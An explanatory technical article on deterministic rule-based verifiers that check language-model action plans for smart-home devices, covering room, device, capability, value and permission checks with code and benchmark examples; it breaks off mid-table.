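# Deterministic cascade verifiers for action plans that language models generate for physical devices

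## What a cascade verifier does and where it sits

A cascade verifier is ordinary program code that sits between a language model and the physical devices the model controls. The model proposes actions, such as turning on a lamp or locking a door, and the code runs each proposal through a fixed series of tests, such as whether the room exists, whether the device is in that room, and whether the device can perform the action. An action that fails any test never reaches the device. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2026) introduced the phrase "deterministic cascade verifier" in *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution*, a paper on smart homes. Hewitt (2026) built much the same thing in *Speaking to the Edge*, a doctoral thesis on voice control, and called it deterministic gatekeeping.

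Most of the direct evidence comes from homes, usually simulated ones, but real home systems now use language models too. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes a home-automation platform whose users can talk to any language model they have connected to it, in the cloud or on their own hardware. According to Consumer Reports, Amazon has been rolling out Alexa+ since March 2025, a version of its voice assistant that runs on large language models.

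### An example home

The example here is a home with four rooms and six devices, slightly altered from the one in Jin and colleagues' worked example. The value ranges are illustrative.

| Room | Device | Current state | Functions and value ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | Reading lamp | on, brightness 65 | turn on, turn off, set brightness (0–100) |
| Living room | Thermostat | target 20 °C | set target temperature (5–30 °C) |
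| Bedroom | Reading lamp | off | turn on, turn off |
| Bedroom | Dehumidifier | off | turn on, turn off, set target humidity (30–80%) |
| Kitchen | Oven | off | turn on, turn off, set temperature (50–250 °C) |
| Entrance | Smart lock | unlocked | lock, unlock |

A table like this is the *home record*, the stored list of rooms, devices, functions and current states. Real ones look similar. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) reprints part of a record from HomeBench, a set of simulated homes and instructions for testing language models. The excerpt describes a light in the master bedroom that is switched on, with its brightness at 65 on a scale of 0 to 100 and its colour given as three numbers.

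A *capability* is a function that a device offers. Dimming is a capability of the living-room lamp but not of the bedroom lamp, which only has a switch.

*Permission* is the right of a particular caller to use a capability. The smart lock can unlock the front door, but the household may want to deny that function to a child's tablet. Home Assistant makes this distinction in its settings for language models. The ordinary device-control tools reach only the devices that the owner has exposed to the assistant, while a wider set of tools works only for administrators and never for the voice satellites around the house. Security engineers sometimes use "capability" to mean the permission itself.

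### From a request to the devices

Suppose someone in this home asks the assistant to turn on the bedroom reading lamp, set the kitchen dehumidifier to 50% and then lock the front door, but the kitchen has no dehumidifier. The request comes from Jin and colleagues.

If the person speaks, the system first has to notice the wake word and then turn sound into text. Hewitt describes these as the usual front end of a voice assistant, with interpretation of the text coming after them. A typed request skips straight to interpretation, which is the job of the *planner*, the language model that turns a request into actions. The planner receives the request together with the home record and some written instructions, and it returns a *plan*, an ordered list of steps. A *step* is one proposed device action in four parts: room, device, capability and parameters. Here the plan would be:

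1. bedroom, reading lamp, turn on, no parameters
2. kitchen, dehumidifier, set target humidity, 50
3. entrance, smart lock, lock, no parameters

A language model produces text, so some code has to extract the steps before anything can test them. This can take several attempts. In an early experiment, *Sasha* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used a parser that first tried to decode the model's reply as it stood. If that failed, it tried only the part inside the outermost curly brackets, in case the model had added conversational text around the plan. If that failed too, it tried to read the text as program code. If none of these worked, it counted the reply as invalid.

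The verifier runs once the steps are in a regular form. It finds the bedroom, the lamp in it and the lamp's switch, so the first step passes. The second step passes the room test but fails the device test, because the record lists no dehumidifier in the kitchen. Jin and colleagues' verifier replaces the failed step with an *error token*, a fixed marker. HomeBench's expected answers include such a marker, which also keeps the later steps in their original positions. The third step passes. The system then sends the two valid steps to the device interface, the software through which programs read and set the devices, and tells the user that the lamp and the lock worked and that it found no kitchen dehumidifier.

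Every command to the devices has to pass through the verifier. If the planner can also call the device interface directly, perhaps through a convenience tool that a developer added later, the tests won't check those calls. The verifier is also limited by its inputs. In Jin and colleagues' design, the three tests use the step and the home record, but not the user's words. If the speech recogniser mishears a request, the resulting steps can pass as easily as the right ones would have.

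### Fixed templates and what replaced them

The second step in the plan above is an *entity hallucination*, which means it names something that does not exist. That can be a device, a room or a function, so a step to dim the bedroom lamp would count too.

Older assistants hardly had this problem, because their designers wrote the accepted sentences in advance. Home Assistant still supports this method, and its *Recognizing intents from user input* gives the template "(turn | switch) on [the] {area} lights". The bar marks a choice, the square brackets an optional word and the curly brackets a slot. The slot takes its value from a list, and for built-in slots Home Assistant makes that list from the names of the home's areas and devices. If a home has no cellar, a request for the cellar lights matches no template and triggers no action. A template can also limit numbers, as in an example in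 *Setting up custom sentences in configuration.yaml* that accepts a volume from 0 to 100.

The drawback was rigidity. Someone who prefers to say "engage the kitchen lights" has to add that sentence to a configuration file, and no list of sentences will cover requests like "make it cozy in here". King and colleagues cite a count of about 3,000 ready-made home routines on the automation service IFTTT, installed nearly two million times. They take this as a sign that the assistants of the day could not meet many goals without manual work.

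Their answer, Sasha, used a language model to interpret commands. In the prototype behind it, the prompt contained the home record and the user's command, the model wrote a plan, and code parsed and executed the plan. This made the system more flexible. When asked to help someone wind down, GPT-4 dimmed the lights to a warm colour, set the thermostat and turned off the television. But when asked not to clean while people were around, it wrote a routine to switch off a cleaning robot that the home didn't have. The researchers had 20 people rate such plans and sorted the complaints into seven kinds of failure. Inventing a device had the second-worst average rating. The worst was using a real but irrelevant device when the home had nothing suitable, such as telling the smart speaker to stop cleaning. Checking that each device exists would catch the invented robot but not the misuse of the speaker.

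*SAGE* (Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) went further by giving the language model a set of tools and letting it choose every next action, with no hand-written decision logic. When the SmartThings device interface rejected a badly formed command, the system returned the error text to the model, which could often correct its mistake. This provided a limited check, but only after the model had tried to act, and only for commands the interface would reject.

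A worse failure than hallucinating a device is *forced grounding*, which means replacing something that does not exist with the nearest thing that does, and acting on that. Jin and colleagues ran SAGE on a HomeBench request to set the dehumidifiers in the store room to 0. The store room had none, and SAGE set the dehumidifiers in the study room to 0 instead. In the example home, forced grounding would mean setting the bedroom dehumidifier to 50% because the kitchen has none. Nothing in such a command would make the device interface reject it. A room-device-capability cascade would also accept it if the planner made the swap before the steps reached the cascade, because the bedroom exists, the dehumidifier is in it and its humidity can be set.

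Invented devices probably don't account for most planner errors. Rivkin and colleagues examined the nine tasks that SAGE with GPT-4 failed in every run. In six, the model had misunderstood a vague command, and in the other three it had addressed the wrong component of a device (a fridge, for example, can have separate refrigerator and freezer components). The sample is small and the model is old, but the result suggests that existence tests catch only some planner errors.

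### Testing an action before it runs

The easiest remedy is to tell the planner not to invent things, and most systems do. The HomeBench prompt instructs the model to use only the listed methods and to output an error marker for devices that do not exist. The prompt in *SMH-Bench* (2026), another smart-home benchmark, similarly forbids fabricating devices or parameters. King and colleagues' prompt also told GPT-4 to reject any goal that the available devices could not achieve, but GPT-4 still produced the plan for the missing robot. A newer model may well follow such instructions more often, but nothing in the prompt enforces them.

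Another remedy is a *learned judge*, a trained model (usually a second language model) that evaluates whether a step or a plan is acceptable. For example, it could evaluate whether heating the oven to 250 °C makes sense in response to "I'm off to work". A judge can take into account factors that no home record lists, but it can also get them wrong.

The cascade verifier takes a third route, and its central idea is more than fifty years old. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a planning program for a robot that had to find its way around rooms and rearrange objects. The program kept a *world model*, a set of logical statements about where everything was. It described each possible action by a name with parameters, a precondition and a list of effects. For the action push(*u*, *x*, *y*), in which the robot pushes object *u* from place *x* to place *y*, the precondition is roughly

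AT(*u*, *x*) ∧ ATR(*x*)

which means that the object is at *x* and the robot is at *x* too. The action is applicable only in a world model from which the program can prove the precondition. A smart-home verifier does a humbler version of this. Its world model is the home record, and the precondition for turning on the bedroom lamp is that the record lists a bedroom, a lamp in it and a switch on the lamp. A table lookup replaces the theorem prover.

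STRIPS used preconditions to search for a plan, whereas a verifier uses them to test a plan that a language model has already written. STRIPS also recorded each action's effects, as one list of statements to add to the world model and another of statements to delete, so it could test the second action against the world as the first would leave it. Jin and colleagues' cascade has no such lists, and it tests every step on its own against the same snapshot of the home, taken before any step runs.

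The full system is called DS-IA (Dual-Stage Intent-Aware). In the first stage, a language model screens the whole request against the home record. Requests that pass go to the second stage, where the planner drafts the steps and the rule cascade tests them.

Only the cascade in DS-IA is deterministic, and the store-room request never reached it. Jin and colleagues present this case as a success for checking before execution, and DS-IA did return an error where SAGE had acted on the wrong room. But the language model in the first stage refused the request before the planner wrote any steps, so the case is evidence about that model's screening rather than about the cascade's rules.

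### What "deterministic" covers

A deterministic verifier always gives the same verdict for the same step and the same home record. This is easy to achieve because the verifier compares a few fields with a stored list and calls no model. Determinism is harder to get from language models. Rivkin and colleagues set their models' temperature, the parameter that controls randomness in the output, to zero, but still ran each test three times because performance remained "somewhat stochastic". With a deterministic verifier, a developer who has logged a step and the home record at that moment can reproduce a bad verdict exactly, fix the rule, and keep the case as a permanent test.

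The guarantee covers only the verifier. The planner may write different plans for the same sentence on different days, and the verifier will then give different answers even though it has not changed. The result for the same step can also change, because the record changes as people move and replace devices.

The verifier also doesn't check whether the record is correct. If the household got rid of the oven and nobody updated the record, the verifier will pass every step that addresses the oven. If somebody has plugged in a new lamp that isn't in the record, the verifier will refuse every step for that lamp. Refusing a correct step is called a *false rejection*. In their comparison of frameworks, Jin and colleagues list the need for a fresh snapshot of the home as DS-IA's main limitation.

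The rules can be wrong, and the verifier will apply them just as consistently. Suppose a programmer adds a test for values and copies the lamp's range of 0 to 100 into the thermostat's entry. The verifier will then approve a target of 90 °C in the living room every time a plan requests it.

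## Checking the room, the device and the capability

Jin and colleagues write a step as a tuple (*r*, *d*, *f*, *p*), for room, device, function and parameters. Their version of the home record is a snapshot of the home at time *t*, and it has three parts. *R* is the set of rooms. *D*ₜ is the set of installed devices, with each device stored as a pair (*d*, *r*) that ties it to its room. *C*ₜ(*d*) is the set of capabilities that device *d* offers at that moment. The cascade has one level for each part:

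- Level 1, the room check: *r* ∈ *R*
- Level 2, the device check: (*d*, *r*) ∈ *D*ₜ
- Level 3, the capability check: *f* ∈ *C*ₜ(*d*)

A step passes only if all three hold. The table below applies the levels to the example home. The first three rows are the plan for the request about the lamp, the dehumidifier and the front door. The last two are extra steps that fail at different levels.

| Step | Room exists | Device is in that room | Device offers the function | Verdict |
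|---|---|---|---|---|
| bedroom, reading lamp, turn on | yes | yes | yes | pass |
| kitchen, dehumidifier, set target humidity, 50 | yes | no | – | fails at level 2 |
| entrance, smart lock, lock | yes | yes | yes | pass |
| cellar, reading lamp, turn on | no | – | – | fails at level 1 |
| bedroom, reading lamp, set brightness, 40 | yes | yes | no | fails at level 3 |

The last row needs some care in code. The home has two reading lamps, and only the one in the living room can dim. In the formula for level 3, *C*ₜ depends on the device alone and not on its room. That works if *d* is a unique identifier such as "bedroom_lamp". But in their definition of *D*ₜ, Jin and colleagues draw *d* from a vocabulary of device types, and names of that sort recur from room to room. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *HomeBench*, write each operation as room, device and method joined by dots, so that a light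 in the master bedroom becomes master_bedroom.light, and other rooms can have a "light" too. If the verifier looks up "reading lamp" without the room, it may find the living-room lamp's capabilities and let the dimming step through. The safe way is to look for the device inside its room:

```python
def check(step, home):
    room = home.rooms.get(step.room)
    if room is None:
        return "no such room"
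    device = room.devices.get(step.device)
    if device is None:
        return "no such device in this room"
    if step.function not in device.functions:
        return "device lacks this function"
    return "pass"
```

Because *C*ₜ describes what devices offer at time *t*, a verifier needs a rule for whether a lamp that is switched off still offers dimming. In one HomeBench example, the master bedroom light is off and the user wants it at 50%. GPT-4o returned an error, which Li and colleagues counted as a mistake because the expected answer only sets the brightness. The *SMH-Bench* prompt instead requires the model to turn on a fan that is off before setting its speed. A verifier that removed "set speed" from the fan's capabilities whenever the fan was off would reject a good plan, because it tests every step against the snapshot taken before the fan started. It seems wiser for level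 3 to cover what the device can do in general and leave out only functions that are really unavailable.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

Jin and colleagues' Algorithm 1 places the three checks inside the whole DS-IA system. It has 26 numbered lines, several of them comments.

In lines 1 to 5, a language model screens the request. It receives the request and the snapshot, and returns a type (valid, invalid or mixed) with written reasoning. Its prompt contains the same three questions as the cascade: whether the room exists, whether the device is in it, and whether the device supports the action. If the type is invalid, the algorithm returns an empty plan and the message "Operation rejected: No valid device." without running the cascade, so the cascade can't correct the model when the model refuses a good request.

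The planner drafts the steps on line 7. Its input includes the screening model's reasoning, which in the worked example already contains the fact that the kitchen has no dehumidifier. Line 8 creates an empty list for the final plan and an empty set for failures.

Lines 9 to 19 are the cascade. For each step in the draft, lines 10, 11 and 12 compute the room check, the device check and the capability check. If all three pass, line 14 appends the step to the final plan. If any fails, line 16 appends the error token instead, and line 17 adds the step's device to the set of failures. Lines 20 to 25 write the message for the user, which is "Success." if the set is empty and otherwise "Executed valid actions. Failed: " followed by the contents of the set. Line 26 returns the plan and the message.

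For the example request, the final set of failures contains only "dehumidifier". According to Jin and colleagues, the user then receives the message "Executed lamps and locks. Failed: Kitchen dehumidifier not found."

The algorithm as printed could not produce that message, because it stores only the device, not the room or the level that failed. The user would get "Executed valid actions. Failed: dehumidifier". That is tolerable for a missing device, but for the dimming step in the table the user would see "Failed: reading lamp" and might look for a dead bulb. The word "executed" is also premature, because the algorithm has not contacted any device by that point.

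Someone implementing the algorithm will run into a few other problems:

- It has no early exit. Even when the device check has failed, line 12 still asks for the capabilities of a device that isn't there, and the program must treat the answer as an empty set or it will crash.
- The planner, as its prompt instructs, may write error markers of its own. Such a marker has no room, device or function, so the loop doesn't say what to do with it. If the code simply copies the marker across, the set of failures stays empty and the user hears "Success." although part of the request was impossible.
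- Line 16 puts an error token into the final plan, but the final plan in the worked example contains only the lamp and the lock.

All of these are easy to fix. The verifier can keep the whole rejected step and the level that stopped it, count the planner's markers as failures, and hold the message until the device interface has replied.

### What the order is for

The order of the checks doesn't affect the verdict, because a step has to pass all of them. Removing the room check wouldn't change the verdict either. Every pair in *D*ₜ contains a room from *R*, so a step whose room doesn't exist would also fail the device check.

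The order of the checks affects the diagnosis. If someone asks for the dehumidifier in the cellar and the house has no cellar, a verifier that starts with the room can report that there is no cellar. One that starts with the device would report that there is no dehumidifier in the cellar, which is true but suggests that the cellar exists. Algorithm 1 runs all three checks and discards the diagnosis. The short function above stops at the first failure and returns the reason.

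Stopping early also saves lookups. The saving hardly matters in a home with six devices and a record held in memory, but it matters somewhat more in a large system. Home Assistant's code for matching commands to devices narrows a list of candidates by one criterion at a time. According to a comment in the code, one early exit is there to avoid lookups in the registries, which are the stored lists of devices and areas.

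That code is the same kind of cascade in a real product, but its checks run in a different order. It filters first by the broad kind of device (light, media player and so on), then by current state if the command requires one, then by name, supported features, narrower class of device, floor and area. It then removes devices that the owner has not exposed to the assistant, and finally deals with duplicate names. Each filter has its own named reason for failure. An area that does not exist and an area with no matching device have separate reasons, which is the distinction between levels 1 and 2. The handler for ordinary device commands also refuses a command with no constraints, since that would address every device in the house.

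The order of the checks can change the explanation for the same request. Suppose someone asks for a sauna in a cellar, and the home has neither. With Jin and colleagues' order, the verifier would report that the cellar is missing. Home Assistant's filters would normally eliminate every candidate by name before checking the area, so the reason would be the missing sauna. Both reasons are true, so a designer can pick whichever is more useful to the household.

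A cascade of filters can also report a misleading reason for a failure, as may have happened in a user's log in the forum thread *Why did my TV not pause?* (2025). The user had given a television the alias "TV", and the planner, a small language model, correctly called the pause function with that name. The matcher returned an error saying that no device matched the name. Nobody in the thread found the cause, but the command also required a device that was currently playing, and Home Assistant's code applies that filter before the name filter. If the record listed the television as idle while another player was running, the state filter would remove the television, and the name filter would find no "TV" among the remaining candidates. The matcher would then report a name mismatch even though the name was correct. To guard against this, a verifier can rerun the failed check on the full record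 before writing its message, and rule out the name as the cause if it matches a device there.

Devices can also detect some errors themselves. *Status Code*, from matter.js, lists the replies defined by Matter, a standard for smart-home devices. It has separate codes for an endpoint (roughly, one functional part of a device) missing from the device, a cluster (a group of related functions) missing from the endpoint, and a command that the cluster does not support. These codes correspond to levels 2 and 3 but are more detailed. Another code covers a sender without authorisation, which concerns permission rather than capability. No code corresponds to level 1, because the address of a Matter command does not include a room. The device can therefore provide a second check on functions, but a dehumidifier will accept a command meant for one in another room.

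### Names and aliases

All three checks compare names, and people don't always use the names in the record. Suppose the family in the example home calls the living room the lounge. If the planner writes "lounge" as the room, the room check fails and the verifier rejects a valid step.

The planner often resolves differences in naming before the verifier runs, because it has the record in its prompt and can translate the user's word into the recorded one. In one HomeBench example, the user asked for the air purifier in the "storage room", the record had "store_room", and GPT-4o wrote "store_room". The answer was still wrong because the room had no air purifier, an error the device check is meant to catch. The verifier can therefore require the exact recorded names and leave the interpretation of everyday language to the planner.

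Looking up a device by name fails when the planner garbles the name. In the forum thread *Switch with alias does not work with Ollama (at least seems so)*, a Home Assistant user described a switched outlet named "Office Outlet" with the alias "Parrot Plug". The instructions to the language model listed both names on one line, separated by a comma. When he asked for the office outlet, the model seems to have combined the two names into one, and the lookup found no such device. Removing the alias fixed the problem. The alias was supposed to make matching easier, but it caused a false rejection of a clear request for an existing outlet. Giving the model each name on its own line, or only the main name, would probably make such mistakes rarer.

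Differences in punctuation and format can cause false rejections too. Li and colleagues marked GPT-4o wrong for putting quotation marks around "fan_only" when setting a heater's mode, because the expected answer has none. They classed 34.39% of the model's errors as departures from the required format, although one answer could fall into several classes. In the same example as printed, the room is "guest_room" in the record but "guest_bedroom" in the expected answer. This may be a mistake in the table, but a strict verifier using that record would reject the benchmark's own solution.

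Accepting approximate name matches would bring forced grounding back inside the component that was supposed to prevent it. Similar spelling is a poor sign that two names refer to the same room. Changing "store room" to "study room" takes three edits, while changing "lounge" to "living room" takes eight. A matcher that allows three edits would therefore reject "lounge" but send a command for a missing store room to the study, which is the same kind of substitution that SAGE made on its own in the dehumidifier case. Matching by meaning would handle "lounge" better, but it might also substitute the bedroom dehumidifier for the one the kitchen doesn't have.

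Loose matching has caused errors in Home Assistant even when every device existed. In *Prefer shorter keys for intent matching*, a note on an older code change, CtrlZvi described a living room with lights named "Living Room West", "Living Room North" and so on, and a group named "Living Room" for all of them. The fuzzy matcher of the time scored these names as equal matches and chose the first. The group came last, so an attempt to adjust the whole room changed only one lamp.

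The present matching code is much stricter. It removes spaces at the ends of a name, ignores capitalization, and then requires an exact match with the device's name, its identifier or one of its aliases. Home Assistant's *Talking to Assist* tells users to say names exactly as they defined them or create an alias. An alias is a second name that the owner has approved for a device or room. Spook, an add-on for Home Assistant, gives "Lounge" and "Sitting area" as example aliases for the living room. With the alias in the record, the verifier can check the room with a plain table lookup instead of guessing. Somebody has to enter the alias first, however. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* recommends adding any name that household members catch themselves using, for rooms as well as devices.

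Two devices or scenes can share an alias. In the thread *Bind assist pipeline aliases to Areas*, a user wanted "lights on" to trigger one lighting scene from the basement's voice satellite and another from the bedroom's. The system replied that multiple devices matched, and activated neither scene. Home Assistant's matcher can break a tie between devices of the same name by using a preferred floor or area. In the television log above, the preferred area is the kitchen, where the owner had placed the voice device. If the tie remains, the matcher rejects the command. A verifier should do the same by default, because picking the first of two equal matches sent CtrlZvi's command to one lamp. Detecting the duplicate when the owner enters the alias is better still.

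Numeric device identifiers avoid spelling mismatches. The SMH-Bench prompt instructs the planner to query a device for its functions and state, and then address it by an identifier such as 7563. An invented number will usually fail the device check. But if the planner swaps two digits and produces the identifier of another real device with the same function, the step passes, and someone reading the log would miss the error, though they would notice a wrong name. A cautious design requires the planner to give both the identifier and the room and device names, and rejects the step if they disagree.

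### After a failed check

Algorithm 1 replaces a failed step with an error token, but a builder could instead drop the step, stop the whole plan, send the error back to the planner, or ask the user.

The error token comes from HomeBench, where it is the string "error_input". Jin and colleagues call the substitution "structurally crucial" because it keeps the later steps in position and prevents the system from leaving them out. This matters when a program scores the plan against an expected answer, but it matters less in a real home. The code that runs the plan has to skip the token because there is no command to send for it, so the lamp and the lock receive the same commands as they would if the verifier had dropped the dehumidifier step. Dropping a step doesn't remove the steps after it either. The token does record that the second part of the request failed, but a separate list of failures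 does that equally well. The danger is dropping a step without any record, because the user then believes that the dehumidifier is running.

*Stopping* the plan means that nothing runs unless every step passes, which is safer when later steps depend on earlier ones. But the three parts of the example request are independent, and stopping would leave the front door unlocked because the kitchen has no dehumidifier. Home Assistant accepts partial success when a command covers several devices. It sends the calls in parallel, notes which ones fail, and raises an error only if none succeeded.

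*Sending the error back* lets the planner try to repair its step. According to its developer documentation, Home Assistant returns a tool's failure to the language model as a result flagged as an error, and developers can choose the wording. The sample code allows up to ten rounds with the model. The error's wording matters, at least for small models. In the television case, the model received a raw dump of the matcher's internal objects, including every constraint it had applied. It then replied that the TV was playing, that there was "no match for the pause command", and that the user should check the device name.

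*Household Task Planning with Multi-Objects State and Relationship Using Large Language Models* (Aoyama, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tests second attempts at choosing an action in a simulated household, where an agent walks around and handles objects. A language model proposes one action at a time. Before the action runs, a language model also judges whether its preconditions hold. To switch something on, for example, the agent must be close to the object, and the object must be off. If the model judges that the preconditions don't hold, a second prompt asks which one fails, and the planner uses the answer to write a new action, which runs without another check.

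The researchers ran the system with and without this check on 312 tasks that change the state of objects, such as turning on all the lights, and on 103 tasks that move objects, such as putting all the plums in the fridge. They used two models and two ways of prompting. These are the success rates:

| Tasks | Model and prompting | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State change | GPT-4o, several prompts | 89.4% | 87.2% |
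| State change | GPT-4o, single prompt | 78.8% | 76.0% |
| State change | GPT-4o-mini, several prompts | 75.0% | 69.6% |
| State change | GPT-4o-mini, single prompt | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Placement | GPT-4o, several prompts | 81.6% | 79.6% |
| Placement | GPT-4o, single prompt | 73.8% | 68.0% |
| Placement | GPT-4o-mini, several prompts | 40.8% | 43.7% |
| Placement | GPT-4o-mini, single prompt | 46.6% | 47.6% |

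The check helped in six of the eight comparisons, but the weaker model did slightly worse with it on the placement tasks. The differences are small. In GPT-4o's better configuration, the difference of two percentage points on the placement tasks is about two tasks out of 103. Aoyama and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

The precondition check did not reduce simulator refusals in GPT-4o's better configuration, although one would expect it to. Refusals ended 11.7% of the placement tasks with and without the check, and on the state-change tasks they rose from 1.0% to 1.9% with it. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the gain on state-change tasks mainly to fewer runs hitting the limit on attempts, because the check stopped the planner from switching on things that were already on. The simulator allows such redundant actions, so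 without the check they wasted steps.

This is weak evidence for the value of regeneration after a *rule-based* check, because a language model made the judgements and its mistakes affected the result. An exact lookup would probably do better on these preconditions, since the simulator stores every object's state and gives the preconditions for each action. But the study illustrates why a repaired step needs to go through the verifier again. In earlier work that Aoyama and colleagues describe, Raman and colleagues used the simulator to find the error and then asked the planner for a corrective action. A failed attempt has little consequence in simulation, but in a home it may already have had some effect.

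Regeneration also has a problem that these success rates don't measure. Suppose the verifier rejects a step because the kitchen has no dehumidifier, and the planner's prompt lists one in the bedroom. The easiest way to generate a step that passes is to switch to the bedroom. The new step satisfies all three levels, but the verifier's feedback has in effect led to forced grounding. More rounds create more chances for this to happen. A reasonable restriction is to accept automatic repairs only when they fix the form of a step, such as a garbled name that resolves to the room and device the user mentioned. If a repair changes the room or the device itself, the system should ask the user first.

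*Asking the user* is the only one of these choices that brings in new information. Jin and colleagues give the example of a bedroom with two lamps and the request "Turn on the lamp." If one lamp is already on, the system should turn on the other without asking. If both are off, it should ask which one. For the missing dehumidifier, the system could ask, "There isn't one in the kitchen. Shall I use the one in the bedroom?" This offers the same substitution as forced grounding, but with the user's consent. The drawback is that questions interrupt the user. When Jin and colleagues ran SAGE with its question tool switched on, it often got stuck asking repeated questions, even on tasks it could have completed alone.

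When a request has independent parts, it makes sense to run the steps that pass and tell the user exactly what failed and why. Interrupting the user with a question is worthwhile when the system can offer a real alternative.

### Where the formula and the algorithm differ

Before they introduce the cascade, Jin and colleagues state the goal of the system as an optimisation problem, their Equation 2. Let *U* be the user's request and *S*ₜ the snapshot. The system should return the plan *A* that maximises

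P(*A* | *U*, *S*ₜ) × I(*A*)

where P is the probability that the language model assigns to the plan, and I(*A*) is 1 if the whole plan is feasible and 0 if it is not. In words, it should return the most probable plan among those in which every step passes.

Algorithm 1 takes one draft plan from the planner and replaces the steps that fail, without comparing plans. Jin and colleagues write that filtering each step enforces the constraint in Equation 2, but filtering at most removes infeasible steps from one plan. It doesn't find the most probable feasible plan.

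The example request shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner gives these probabilities to three plans:

| Plan | Probability | Feasible |
|---|---|---|
| bedroom lamp on, *kitchen* dehumidifier to 50, lock the door | 0.7 | no |
| bedroom lamp on, *bedroom* dehumidifier to 50, lock the door | 0.2 | yes |
| bedroom lamp on, lock the door | 0.1 | yes |

Equation 2 rules out the top plan and selects the one with the bedroom dehumidifier, since 0.2 is more than 0.1. This is forced grounding, and it is the optimal solution under Equation 2. Algorithm 1 starts from the top plan, removes the dehumidifier and keeps the lamp and the lock, which is what the user would want. So the algorithm is better than the objective it is supposed to implement, because it doesn't search for a replacement.

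A builder could get closer to the formula by sampling many plans and keeping the most probable one that passes, or by restricting the planner's output as it writes so that it can only produce names from the record. Both methods guarantee steps that pass the three levels, but they also push the planner towards a real device when it should report that there is none. With either method, the planner must always be able to write an error token, and that token must be accepted as part of a plan.

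The other gap is that none of the three levels uses the parameters *p*, although Jin and colleagues include them in every tuple. Setting the kitchen oven to 900 °C passes, because the kitchen exists, the oven is in it and its temperature can be set. A command to set the temperature also passes if it contains no number. The record often already has the information needed to check the parameters, such as the brightness range in the HomeBench excerpt that *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* reprints.

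## Checking values, units and permissions

If the three basic checks let through a command to heat the kitchen oven to 900 °C, the oven's own electronics would probably reject it. But they would accept 250 °C, the top of the oven's range, although a household may consider that too hot for an appliance that a language model can switch on. They would also accept a moderate 180 °C sent from a child's tablet.

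Suppose this household caps the oven at 220 °C and lets only adults heat it. All five steps below pass the basic checks and should still fail:

| Step for the kitchen oven | Problem | Check needed |
|---|---|---|
| set temperature, 900 °C | above the household's limit | range |
| set temperature, "hot" | a word instead of a number | type |
| set temperature, nothing else | no temperature | required value |
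| set temperature, 200 °F | the oven works in Celsius | unit |
| turn on, sent from the child's tablet | the tablet may not heat the oven | permission |

The unit error is the hardest of these to notice. If a user asks for 200 °F (93 °C) and the unit is lost, the oven accepts 200 because it is within range and heats to 200 °C.

### A rule file for one device

The limits belong in a file, so that someone can change them without touching the verifier's code. For the oven, the file could look like this:

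```yaml
kitchen:
  oven:
    turn_on: { permission: oven.heat }
    turn_off: { permission: oven.stop }
    set_temperature:
      permission: oven.heat
      parameters:
        value: { range: [50, 220] }
        unit: { options: [celsius] }
    set_label:
      permission: oven.label
      parameters:
        text: { max_length: 20, pattern: "[A-Za-z0-9 ]+" }
```

Turning the oven off has its own permission, so the household can let the tablet stop the oven but not heat it. The label function, which changes the name on the oven's display, is an addition to the example home that shows a rule for text. Once a step has passed the basic checks, this code applies the rule for its function:

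```python
import re

def check_rule(step, rule, granted):
    if rule.get("permission") not in granted:
        return "caller lacks permission"
    limits = rule.get("parameters", {})
    if set(step.parameters) != set(limits):
        return "missing or unknown parameter"
    for name, limit in limits.items():
        value = step.parameters[name]
        if "range" in limit:
            low, high = limit["range"]
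            if type(value) not in (int, float):
                return f"{name} is not a number"
            if not low <= value <= high:
                return f"{name} is out of range"
        elif "options" in limit:
            if value not in limit["options"]:
                return f"{name} is not an accepted option"
        elif "pattern" in limit:
            if type(value) is not str or len(value) > limit["max_length"]:
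                return f"{name} is not text or is too long"
            if not re.fullmatch(limit["pattern"], value):
                return f"{name} has a forbidden character"
        else:
            return f"no rule for {name}"
    return "pass"
```

Small changes to this code would let invalid values through. Python treats "true" as a kind of whole number, so a looser type test would accept it as a brightness of 1. Python's JSON reader also accepts NaN, which stands for an undefined number, and every ordering comparison with NaN is false. The code above rejects NaN because it checks whether the value is inside the range. If it checked whether the value was below the minimum or above the maximum, NaN would pass. The text pattern has to match the whole text, because one that only had to match the beginning would allow anything after the first valid character.

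The system has to supply the set of granted permissions, because it can detect whether a request came from the tablet or a parent's phone. If the planner writes the caller's identity into the step, it can write the wrong one.

The unit check depends on the planner in a similar way. If the user says "200" and the planner assumes Celsius, the step passes. If the planner writes Fahrenheit, the verifier could also convert 200 °F to 93 °C and test that value against the range.

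### The gatekeeper in a voice assistant

Hewitt designed her gatekeeper around three errors she had seen in language models' output: an invented device, an invented attribute and a wrong value. An attribute is a device setting that a command can change, such as brightness. A value is wrong if it has the wrong type or format, lies outside a numeric range, or isn't on the list of accepted options.

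The gatekeeper is part of a voice assistant that runs entirely on hardware in the home. A small device with a microphone and a screen, the ESP-Box, listens for the wake word and streams the command to a computer with a graphics card. There, the speech recogniser Whisper transcribes the command, and the language model Qwen2.5 proposes changes to the home and writes a short explanation for the user. The gatekeeper tests the changes and forwards those that pass to the devices, which in Hewitt's set-up were microcontrollers with LEDs that stood in for appliances. The model writes its explanation before the gatekeeper tests the changes, so unless the system replaces the explanation after a refusal, the user may hear that a change has happened when it hasn't.

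Her rule file covers 24 devices and doubles as the home record, because each entry holds the current state next to the accepted values. It has no separate level for rooms. The room is part of the device's name, as in "bedroom_window". The values follow three kinds of rule:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| List of options | front door lock: locked or unlocked |
| Range with unit and step size | heating: 14 to 35 °C in steps of 0.5 |
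| No restriction | what the television plays |

The script that applies the rules stays the same from home to home, and only the file changes. Even simple lists need care, because the alias problem that affects device names affects values too. The file accepts both "gray" and "grey" as colours and three spellings of Disney's streaming service. It has no rule for the time of the alarm clock, so it would allow an alarm for 27:80. A text pattern for hours and minutes would prevent this, but it would have to accept both 9:00 and 09:00. Step sizes can also cause false rejections. Steps of 0.5 are safe, but computers can't store 0.1 exactly, so a naive test for steps of 0.1 can reject a correct value.

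Hewitt evaluated the assistant on 390 recorded commands, which a laptop played aloud to the ESP-Box from 40 cm away. She used two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters:

| | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
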